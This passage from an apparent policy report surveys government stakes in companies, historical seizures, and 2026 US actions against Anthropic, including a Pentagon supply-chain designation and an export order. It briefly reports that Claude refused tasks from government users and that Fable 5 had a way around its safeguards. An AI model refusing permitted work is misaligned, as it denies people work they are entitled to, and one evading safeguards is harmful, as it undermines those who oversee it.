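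Lutnick apparently did not have to cast a formal veto, so counting vetoes would miss the most important use of the share so far.

Most of the other stakes seem to have had no such effect. *When Washington Takes a Stake*, an analysis by the investment bank Jefferies, describes the government's stakes as typically passive minority holdings, with U.S. Steel as the exception. Intel has reportedly cut about 15 percent of its workforce since the government became its largest shareholder, even though job creation was one of the aims of the CHIPS Act, which suggests that officials were not managing the company.

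So far, the government has used its rights as a shareholder to override a company's decision in one well-documented case. That is one of 48 deals (2 percent), but it is also the only deal that included a broad golden share. One company is a very small sample, but the contrast fits the deals' legal terms. A forecast about a government stake in an AI lab should therefore depend much more on whether the stake includes a veto than on its size.

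Officials can also put pressure on a company's customers. Mallaby cites a New York Times report that Lutnick called technology executives, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and urged them to consider Intel for chips. If the government owned part of OpenAI, it would have a similar reason to steer federal contracts toward OpenAI and away from Anthropic.

However, a government can direct a company without owning shares in it. Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government, which owned no part of either company, 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China because they needed export licenses. Before the government had any shares in Intel, Trump also demanded that its chief executive resign, and the executive kept his job after the government bought shares. This makes it hard to separate the effect of a stake from the effect of whatever leverage produced it.

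### Will the deals continue after this administration?

All 48 deals came from one administration, and they are not independent. The Commerce Department announced nine of them in one week in May 2026, using the same law and similar terms. The 48 deals are closer to a handful of policy decisions, so the figure of "27 a year" is less precise than it looks.

The practice will probably outlast Trump. Sanders wanted the government to take equity in return for CHIPS Act subsidies in 2022, so the idea has support on the left. Biden's officials also considered a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. In December 2025 Congress raised the investment ceiling of the Development Finance Corporation, the government's development bank, from $60 billion to $205 billion and widened its power to buy shares. The moeonmargin blog counts the unused part of that ceiling as money available for stakes,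 but the ceiling also covers loans and insurance. The Senate's version of the 2027 defense bill would create a Treasury account for defense equity investments and limit the size of each position. Jefferies expects the deals to survive changes of government, though an investment bank has an interest in telling clients to expect more of them.

The legal basis for these deals is weaker than you might expect from the number of them. Roytburg notes that the Development Finance Corporation is the only agency involved with clear authority from Congress to own shares. An Intel shareholder has sued in Delaware to cancel Intel's deal, arguing that the board gave away about $11 billion in stock for nothing meaningful in return. A ruling against Intel could make other boards more reluctant to hand over shares. The policy is also not especially popular, with almost half of Americans calling partial government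 ownership of US companies a bad idea in a July 2026 poll reported by International Business Times' *Trump Administration Is Taking Ownership In Private Companies* (2026).

New deals could stop abruptly in January 2029, but the government would probably still hold its existing stakes. After the 2008 crisis, it wanted to sell quickly but took until 2012 to sell its last shares in the insurer AIG and until 2013 to sell its last General Motors shares. Hillman says officials now pay very little attention to how they will exit. The U.S. Steel veto has no expiry date for most decisions, so the next president would have to choose to give it up.

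For strategic companies that depend on federal money or permission, the recent rate is the better starting point for forecasts that end before 2029. For later years, a rate between the recent one and the near-zero rate before 2025 seems more reasonable, but the evidence does not narrow that range much.

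## How often do governments take over companies outright?

The US government has taken over companies mainly in wars and financial crises, and it has given most of them back. It seized more than fifty businesses during the Second World War. It does not appear to have seized any solvent, American-owned company since June 1952, when the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. European governments have taken control of several companies against their owners' will since 2022, but the main cases all involved Russian or Chinese owners.

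### American seizures and rescues

| Business | Trigger | Length of control | Payment to owners | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads, 1917 | War, freight congestion | 26 months | Annual payment based on past earnings | Returned March 1920 |
| Telephone and telegraph, 1918 | War, threatened strike | 12 months | Annual payments | Returned mid-1919 |
| Plants, mines and other firms, 1941–45 | War, mostly labor disputes | Days to more than a year | Varied, some through the courts | Returned |
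| General Aniline & Film, 1942 | Enemy ownership | 23 years | Part of the sale proceeds | Sold in 1965 |
| Steel mills, 1952 | Threatened strike in the Korean War | 55 days | None | Court ruling |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 | Feared insolvency | Over 17 years | Almost none | Not returned by the end of 2025 |
| AIG, 2008 | Near-bankruptcy | 4 years | Shareholders kept about a fifth | Last shares sold in 2012 |
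| General Motors, 2009 | Bankruptcy | 4½ years | None for the old shareholders | Last shares sold in 2013 |

President Wilson took over the railroads in December 1917, when freight for the war in Europe had jammed the eastern ports. He used a 1916 law that let the president run transport systems in wartime. Congress then guaranteed the owners an annual payment equal to their average operating income over the three years to June 1917. The government lost more than $1 billion on the arrangement before it returned the lines.

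The closest American precedent for taking over a solvent, domestic technology company is the government's takeover of the telephone system during World War I. In July 1918 Congress authorized President Wilson to take over the telegraph and telephone networks after Western Union refused to accept a labor board's ruling on union members and its operators threatened to strike. The Post Office then controlled the whole Bell telephone system as well as the telegraphs, although Bell's managers stayed in their jobs. The government kept control for more than eight months after the fighting stopped. The Navy had taken over commercial radio stations in 1917, and after the war it asked Congress for a permanent government monopoly on radio. Congress refused, and the private companies got their stations back in 1920.

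The government seized companies far more often in the Second World War. EBSCO's *Wartime seizure power and the Supreme Court* puts the number at more than fifty, or at least ten a year. Most seizures followed a strike or an employer's refusal to accept a labor ruling. *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020) counts more than four dozen that arose from labor disputes. Many were brief. The Army held North American Aviation, which built military aircraft, for about three weeks in 1941, and the Navy took over the aircraft maker Brewster for about a month in 1942 because of poor management.

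The government also seized companies outside the arms industry. It seized the retailer Montgomery Ward twice, and in April 1944 soldiers carried the chairman out of his office in his chair. ABA Journal's *April 8, 1952* notes that Truman later handed operations back quietly. The courts sometimes made the government pay for losses. In 1951 the Supreme Court awarded one coal company $2,241.46 for losses caused by a wage increase that the government imposed during a 1943 seizure.

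Enemy ownership led to a much longer seizure than any strike did. In 1942 the government seized General Aniline & Film, a large maker of dyes and photographic products, because the German chemical group IG Farben owned it through a Swiss holding company. Officials appointed its managers until 1965, when the government sold the shares to the public.

### The steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union gave notice of a nationwide strike. A few hours before it was due to start, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over and run most of the country's steel mills. He did so because almost all weapons depended on steel, according to the US Supreme Court's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). He reported the seizure to Congress, which took no action, and the companies sued.

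The Court ruled 6–3 against Truman on June 2, holding that neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him the power to seize the mills. Congress had earlier refused to authorize seizures to settle labor disputes. Korman writes in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that nobody expected Truman to lose, because most of the justices were his friends or former allies.

The ruling did not outlaw seizure. In a concurring opinion that later courts have relied on, Justice Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action and weakest when the president acts against its will. Truman had taken over the railroads in 1950 under the same 1916 law that Wilson used, and he kept them for almost 21 months. The president can also still take possession of a plant that refuses a defense order, under a section of the 1948 draft law. But the Defense Production Act's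 power to requisition private property lapsed in 1953.

Seizures also became rare for reasons other than the ruling. Since 1947, presidents have been able to ask a court to suspend a strike that threatens the country, which removed the most common reason for seizing a company. No later war has required the same mobilization of American industry.

### The rescues of 2008 and 2009

The government next took control of large companies in the financial crisis. It demanded 79.9 percent of the insurer AIG in return for an $85 billion loan, and it received about 61 percent of General Motors through its bankruptcy. Both boards agreed, though AIG's had little choice. An AIG shareholder later sued, and in 2015 a judge found that the Federal Reserve had no authority to take the shares. He awarded no damages, because the shareholders would probably have lost everything without the loan. An appeals court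 threw out the claim in 2017.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy and guarantee home loans, are the exception to the pattern of handing companies back. Their regulator took over their management in September 2008 and still controlled them at the end of 2025. From 2012 the Treasury took nearly all their profits. It put about $191 billion into the companies and received about $301 billion. Shareholders argue that the companies were never insolvent, and in 2023 a jury awarded them $612 million over the 2012 change to the profit terms. If the shareholders are right about 2008, this is the only American takeover of solvent companies since 1952. But the companies already depended on implicit federal backing, which few technology companies have.

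### Atomic energy

The United States has reserved an entire technology to the state only once, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act made a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, the owner of all fissionable material and of nearly every plant that could produce it. It barred patents on atomic weapons and on the production of fissionable material, and cancelled existing ones with compensation. It also automatically made most information about atomic energy secret, whoever had discovered it.

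Few owners lost a business, because the government had already paid for almost everything during the war. The law mainly kept companies out of an industry where they had worked only as contractors. It shows that Congress will close off a technology if it considers the technology dangerous enough, but not that Congress would take one away from private developers.

Congress reversed much of this eight years later. The 1954 revision let companies own nuclear reactors under license, see some of the secret information and patent civilian inventions. The government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964 and a monopoly on enriching uranium until the 1990s. The secrecy rules and the ban on weapons patents are still in force. The 1954 act also lets the government take back nuclear material and operate licensed plants during a war or national emergency declared by Congress.

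### Nexperia

Nexperia, which British ministers ordered in 2022 to sell most of its Welsh chip factory, makes simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. It is based in the Netherlands and was once part of the electronics company Philips. Wingtech, a Chinese company, bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

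In June 2025, before the Dutch government intervened at Nexperia, US officials warned it that the company might lose access to the American market if Zhang Xuezheng, Nexperia's chief executive and Wingtech's controlling shareholder, stayed in his post. Dutch News' *US officials had warned about "problematic" Nexperia in June* (2025) reports this from court papers. In late September, the United States extended its trade restrictions to companies at least half owned by a restricted firm, such as Wingtech.

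On September 30, the Dutch economics minister used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had invoked before. His order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff for up to a year. It also let him block or reverse company decisions while ordinary production continued, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). He accused Zhang of improperly moving production capacity, money and technology to a foreign company that Zhang owned. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the act sets few conditions for using these powers, which leaves ministers wide discretion.

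A court suspended Zhang the next day, after some of Nexperia's managers complained about him. The court, Amsterdam's Enterprise Chamber, which handles company disputes, also transferred the voting rights in the shares to a Dutch lawyer, Just Auto reports. In rulings over the following two weeks, summarized by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, the judges found good reasons to doubt how Zhang had run the company. They cited a conflict of interest over large orders that Nexperia had placed with another of his companies, and broken promises to the Dutch government about governance.

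China responded in October by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers around the world rushed to find chips. Beijing lifted the block after President Trump met Xi Jinping at the end of the month, according to The Independent's *Court orders investigation into China-owned chipmaker Nexperia*. On November 19 the Dutch minister suspended his order, which had been in force for 50 days. In the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), he called the suspension a constructive step. After that, Nexperia only had to keep reporting transfers of production and know-how.

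Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia, because the court's measures were separate from the minister's and stayed in place. In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation into Nexperia's management, which Nexperia welcomed in its *Update on company developments* (2026). In May Wingtech sued in Dongguan, China, for 8 billion yuan and the return of control, and a court there froze about 2.1 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets. In November Nexperia asked a Dutch court for damages that it put at $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

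On November 11, 2026, the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia or face fines of up to €300 million. It also let the officials it had appointed look for investors who might buy a minority or majority stake in the company. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports Wingtech's claim that the officials had proposed leaving it the Chinese subsidiaries and only a minority stake in the rest. Wingtech calls this expropriation. The officials deny that they are preparing to sell a majority stake or divide the company, though they say Wingtech already controls the Chinese subsidiaries in practice.

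Whether the Netherlands seized Nexperia depends on whether the court's actions count as the state's. The minister's order alone is a form of direction, because he obtained a veto but never took over the management. The court removed the management and the owner's votes, but at the request of company insiders and under ordinary company law, and the government says it played no part in that decision. Wingtech argues in its appeal that the state's role made the proceedings unfair. The combined effect is close to a seizure, because more than a year after the order Wingtech still owned a solvent chip company but could not run it.

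### Russian energy companies and British Steel

Germany took over several Russian-owned energy companies after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Gazprom tried to give up and liquidate its German subsidiary, which owned large gas storage sites. The government appointed the national network regulator as trustee in April and nationalized the company in November. In September it also put two subsidiaries of the oil company Rosneft under trusteeship. They held a majority stake in the refinery that supplies much of Berlin's fuel. Rosneft kept its shares but lost its voting rights, and the government renewed the arrangement every six months. Poland also took over Gazprom-linked gas companies, according to ClickOrlando's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* (2026), which calls such takeovers rare but not unprecedented in Europe.

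The Chinese company Jingye bought British Steel in March 2020 for about £53 million (China Economic Review, *Chinese owner of British Steel seeks compensation after state takeover*, 2026). Five years later, Jingye was considering closing the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, the last in Britain to make steel from raw materials. In April 2025 Parliament passed an emergency law in a single day, the *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Bill*, which let ministers direct how a steel company used its assets and take control of them if the company disobeyed.

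For the next 15 months the government paid for raw materials and wages at British Steel, which Jingye still owned. The bill had reached about £555 million by June 2026, according to Argus Media, more than ten times what Jingye had paid for the business. Sale talks failed. The UK government's *New legislation gives government power to bring British Steel into public ownership* says ministers did not believe any deal would give taxpayers acceptable value. Parliament then passed a second law, and British Steel entered public ownership on July 16, 2026, as Railway PRO's *British Steel enters public ownership to safeguard UK steel industry* reports.

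An independent valuation will decide whether Jingye receives anything, according to *U.K. owes compensation for British Steel losses* (2026). In a statement reported in Global Times' *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization* (2026), Jingye called the offer "virtually zero." The company has begun consultations under an investment treaty, which could lead to arbitration. Britain went from directing British Steel to owning it in stages, and each stage made the next easier to justify because the government was already paying the bills. Counting only the nationalization would date the takeover more than a year too late.

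### Expropriation of foreign companies

The largest counts of takeovers come from research on developing countries. Stephen Kobrin, a political scientist, counted acts of expropriation in *Expropriation as an Attempt to Control Foreign Firms in LDCs* (1984). An act is the forced transfer of ownership of any number of foreign firms in one industry, in one country, in one year. It can be a formal nationalization, a takeover without legal process, a forced sale or a forced contract renegotiation. Regulation that only reduces a company's value does not count.

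An earlier version of Kobrin's data, published in 1980, recorded 511 acts against 1,535 firms in 76 countries between 1960 and 1976, about 30 a year. Acts peaked at 83 in 1975. Michael Minor extended the series to 1992 in *The Demise of Expropriation as an Instrument of LDC Policy* (1994) and found only a few acts a year in the early 1980s and almost none by the end of the decade. Christopher Hajzler's *Expropriation of Foreign Direct Investments* (2012) covers 1993 to 2006, when expropriation returned on a much smaller scale.

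Oil and mining companies were the most exposed to takeovers in all these periods, relative to their share of foreign investment. A mine cannot move, and by the time it is profitable the owner has already paid to develop it, so the government can take it with less fear of losing what makes it valuable. It is harder for a government to benefit from taking over a manufacturer that depends on its parent company for new technology.

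Kobrin and Minor studied only developing countries, so their figures don't give a rate for companies in rich countries, and the concentration of takeovers in poorer countries partly reflects how they chose their samples. The counts also leave out the foreign firms that governments left alone, so they can't be used to calculate the share of foreign firms taken over.

To explain the decline, Kobrin argued that governments had expropriated companies to control them, and that they stopped as they became better at controlling companies through taxes and regulation. If he was right, fewer seizures do not necessarily mean less state control.

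### Solvent technology companies in peacetime

Nearly all the American and recent European takeovers followed a war, an insolvency, a threatened loss of supply or a conflict with a foreign owner. Several had more than one of these causes. The Nexperia takeover involved both a foreign owner and fears about supply, and the German takeovers also happened during a war, though Germany was not fighting in it.

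The main exceptions in rich democracies came from election promises. Britain's Labour government nationalized the country's main aircraft makers in 1977, and France's Socialist government took over five large industrial groups in 1982. The French groups included Thomson, which made defense electronics and semiconductors, and CGE, which made telephone equipment. The owners were domestic, the countries were at peace, and most of the companies were solvent. Both governments passed laws to take over the companies and compensated the owners. France had to increase its compensation after its constitutional court rejected the first formula. Later governments began selling the British companies in 1981 and the French ones in 1986.

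The United States has no comparable case. If about 20 American technology companies were important to national security at any given time from 1953 to 2025, that makes 1,460 company-years without a seizure. When an event has not occurred in n trials, its true rate is probably below 3/n, which here is about 0.2 percent per company per year. This bound assumes that company-years are independent and that conditions stay much the same, and a major war would break both assumptions.

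Presidents seized domestic companies in both world wars and the Korean War, but not in the large wars since (Vietnam, the Gulf, Afghanistan and Iraq). In the First World War the government took over entire industries at once, so every large telephone company faced the same outcome. The peacetime rate of 0.2 percent or less would have been nearly useless for predicting the takeover of Bell in 1918.

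## What have governments already ordered AI developers to do?

In 2026 the US government gave a frontier AI lab a binding order, though no government is known to have seized such a lab. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two latest models, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone. The department withdrew the order 18 days later. The Pentagon had already excluded Anthropic from military contracts in March, after the company refused to drop two limits on how the armed forces could use its models. Two courts have since disagreed about whether that exclusion was lawful.

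| Date in 2026 | Action | Legal basis | Type | Outcome by late November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Pentagon threatens to make Anthropic supply its models without limits on use | Defense Production Act | Threat of direction | Never carried out |
| February 27 | Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic | None cited | Exclusion from contracts | Court blocked it |
| February 27 | Hegseth tells military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic | None cited | Exclusion, extended to private customers | Court blocked it |
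| March 3 | Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Exclusion from contracts | Court struck it down |
| March 3 | Pentagon makes the same designation under another law | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Exclusion from contracts | Court upheld it; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
| June 12 | Commerce Department requires a license for foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Direction | Withdrawn June 30 |
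| June 26 | Another developer limits a model's release at the government's request | Voluntary, alongside the June 2 executive order | Request, not an order | Company called it a short-term step |

Excluding a company from government contracts is a weaker measure than giving it orders, because the company can still sell the same product to everyone else. Exclusion does more damage when officials also tell private customers to stop buying, as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did in this case.

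### The dispute over military use

US intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The Pentagon cleared the company for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes this history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

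Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

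On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He would also bar it from working with any federal agency or anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President compel certain production, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats seem contradictory, since together they imply that Anthropic was both too dangerous to buy from and too important to do without. Lin later treated the contradiction as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage.

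Amodei refused publicly on February 26. In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies that depended on it up to six months to comply and threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful during that time. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defense.

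The formal designation of March 3 was narrower than Hegseth's post. It barred Anthropic's products from national-security systems but did not forbid contractors from using them in their other business. Anthropic told the court that the measures together would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

The government never used the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, but its threat to do so counts as an intervention for the same reason that a CFIUS objection counts when the buyer then abandons the deal.

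### Two laws and two rulings

On March 9 Anthropic sued in two courts because the designation rested on two laws. A company can challenge a designation under the first law, passed in 2010, in a federal trial court. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear a challenge to a designation under the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

The two laws' definitions differ slightly. The 2010 law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national-security system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it. The 2018 law has a similar list but refers to "any person" and ends with the broader phrase "otherwise manipulate."

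In California, Lin suspended the measures in late March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on August 27. She found that officials had punished the company for criticizing the government, which violates the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the 2010 law's definition. The Pentagon's entire justification was a four-page memo that Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote after Trump's and Hegseth's posts.

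The Pentagon's reasons also changed during the case. In mid-March Michael told the court that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. The Pentagon did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access a model once the military has installed it. A week later Michael dropped the claim, and the government then argued that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged update. Lin also pointed to an email Michael sent Amodei the day after the designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal.

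One of Anthropic's arguments, based on the Supreme Court's 1952 steel ruling, was that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. Judge Lin held that Anthropic had not shown this, and her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Courts are therefore likely to be much more tolerant of a president who stops buying from a company than of one who takes it over.

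The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, weighing financial harm to one company against judicial management of military technology during an active conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At the May hearing, though, Judge Karen Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). The Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on June 3, and Anthropic responded with a second petition, which Foretek describes as protective (*Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, 2026).

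On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that a supply-chain risk depends on what a company does, not why. He read "manipulate" to mean arranging or controlling something, with no hostile motive required. Henderson, dissenting, wrote that Congress had aimed the law at deceptive and subversive acts, and that the majority's reading turns any contractor willing to enforce limits the Pentagon considers unreasonable into a security risk. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) sets out both readings.

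The difference in wording explains part of the split between the courts, since "person" describes Anthropic more easily than "adversary" does. But the judges also disagreed about the facts. Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. The D.C. Circuit found that they had acted over a contract term they considered essential, and that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority also noted that Claude had more than once refused tasks from government users. Lin had looked at one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

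The government's main argument is that elected officials, rather than a supplier, should decide how the military fights within the law. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, says a company cannot both embed itself in military systems and keep a private veto over lawful operations. The court's majority also worried that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and make an operation fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

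Critics answer that Anthropic stated its limits openly in a contract, which is the opposite of sabotage. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, says the ruling turned a defense against foreign espionage into a way to coerce suppliers. Nobody in the case denied the Pentagon's right to buy from someone else. The government's argument is a good reason to do that, but a weaker reason for a formal designation, because the Pentagon could have ended the contract without one.

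On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The petition was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Appeals courts grant very few such petitions, though, so his forecast depends on how closely this case resembles those three.

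Until the court decides, the Pentagon can use the 2018 law to keep Anthropic out of its own systems. Lin's ruling still blocked the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott when the D.C. Circuit issued its decision, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

### The export order of June 12

In the second week of June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a more restricted version of Mythos 5, which only selected organizations could use. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department citing national security, and both models were offline by that evening.

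The letter was an "is informed" letter, which the department uses under export-control law to tell one company privately that it needs a license for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, without a public rule. Officials have used such letters fairly regularly to stop American firms from selling chips or chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese buyers. The government does not publish them, though they often come before a broader public restriction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

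This letter required a license before any foreign person could use either model. Under export-control law, releasing sensitive technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, so the order covered foreign users in America and Anthropic's own foreign employees as well as customers abroad. An online service can usually detect which country a user connects from, but not the user's nationality. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign nationals at short notice, so it cut off everyone's access to both models. Its other models stayed available.

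The US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5, citing a way around the model's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disagreed that this justified recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It said applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases by frontier developers.

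The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a license when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

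Mayer Brown, a law firm, finds problems with how the department used both. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled item, as distinct from the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or its source code. Since 2009 it had publicly advised that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer never receives the underlying technology. Members of Congress had introduced a bill to give the department power over remote access, and that bill would be unnecessary if the department already had the power. And a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence is an odd basis for restricting every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing, among other things, that it exceeded the department's authority.

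Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive capabilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. No federal law lets officials hold back a dangerous model, but a letter takes effect immediately. Just Security, a law and policy journal, suggests that the administration may have no tool except one-off private orders unless it accepts broader safety rules. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. The dispute was therefore mainly about how the state should use this power, and with what evidence, rather than whether it should have it.

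The department began to ease its restrictions two weeks later. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter that let certain trusted partners and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, and restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff. The partners were American organizations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the public model, stayed offline.

Lutnick dropped the license requirement for both models on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 the next day. In return, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic promised to watch for and address security problems, contribute to standards for later models, and tell officials about malicious use. The bargain resembles Nvidia and AMD's revenue-sharing deal, except that Anthropic gave commitments instead of money.

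This was direction, not seizure, because the government did not take the models, run the company or ask for shares. The quick withdrawal probably kept a court from ruling on whether the order was legal, so the department could use the same legal theory again.

### The executive order and other developers

On June 2, ten days before the letter, Trump signed an executive order meant to make such interventions more orderly. It set up a framework in which developers could choose to let officials examine the security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before public release, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

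Cooperating with officials before a release does not protect a company from later restrictions. Anthropic said it had worked with the US government for weeks before the launch to test Fable 5's safeguards, but the department restricted the model within days. A foreign buyer that clears a CFIUS review gets a safe harbor against a second review, but no one has offered AI developers similar protection.

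The order's effect on other companies became apparent on June 26. Mayer Brown reports that another, unnamed developer had shown the government its next models before launch. At the government's request, the company released them first to a small group of partners and told officials who the partners were. The company described this as a short-term step toward wider availability within weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later releases.

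The delay does not meet this report's definition of direction, because the company could legally have refused. But it agreed two weeks after officials forced a competitor's models offline, and it could reasonably have feared the same treatment. The Cairo Review predicted that Washington would first gain visibility into the labs and later a say over certain releases. The government got both in June 2026.

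The episode also shows why a count of orders to AI labs will probably be too low. The public knows about the June 12 letter because Anthropic announced it. Nvidia, a listed company, told investors about similar notices on its chips in 2022 and 2025, but a privately held lab has no such duty. A lab could hardly hide an order that took a popular product offline, but it could easily stay quiet about one that delayed a model unknown outside the company.

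### Did the orders change what Anthropic did?

Anthropic did not accept the Pentagon's terms on military use. It kept both restrictions after the ultimatum, the ban and the designation, and the government's own lawyers told Lin that its valuation had risen since. The export order worked within hours. Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon, which was one customer among many, but ignoring an export control is a crime.

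However, the government gained little from the 18 days. When Anthropic objected to the order, it described extensive monitoring of Fable 5 for misuse, so some of its later commitments may have required nothing new. Officials did not publicly gain a permanent say over the company's releases, if they wanted one.

Both disputes involved Anthropic, so it is hard to say what they imply for OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Just Security noted speculation that officials had singled out Anthropic because of its fight with the Pentagon. But in April Amodei had what Lin's order describes as productive talks with White House officials about Mythos, and several agencies were already using it or preparing to. A simpler possibility is that Anthropic had released the model with the most worrying cyber capabilities. If so, the risk of an order falls on whichever lab is ahead, not on Anthropic in particular. The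 June 26 request to another developer supports this, but it is only one case.

### Chinese instructions to AI companies

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion. The national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials tested companies' models by asking them large numbers of questions, many on politically sensitive subjects. A Chinese lab therefore needs the state's agreement before each public launch, a requirement that in effect applied to an American lab for 18 days.

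Instructions to particular companies are harder to document because Beijing rarely publishes them and press accounts rely on unnamed sources. In early 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travel to the United States. That September, according to the Financial Times, the internet regulator told large technology companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop testing and ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The chip instruction counts as direction because it restricted what companies could buy. The travel advice is closer to pressure, although the authorities went further with the founders of Manus by barring them from leaving China.

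The Financial Times also reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged the Chinese lab DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips instead of Nvidia's. The training failed, the release slipped, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training. If the account is right, the state influenced a major technical decision without a formal order, and the lab could still reverse it.

There is no well-documented case of the Chinese state seizing a leading AI developer, which fits The Cairo Review's argument that Beijing has little need to do so.

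## What have forecasters predicted, and from which precedents?

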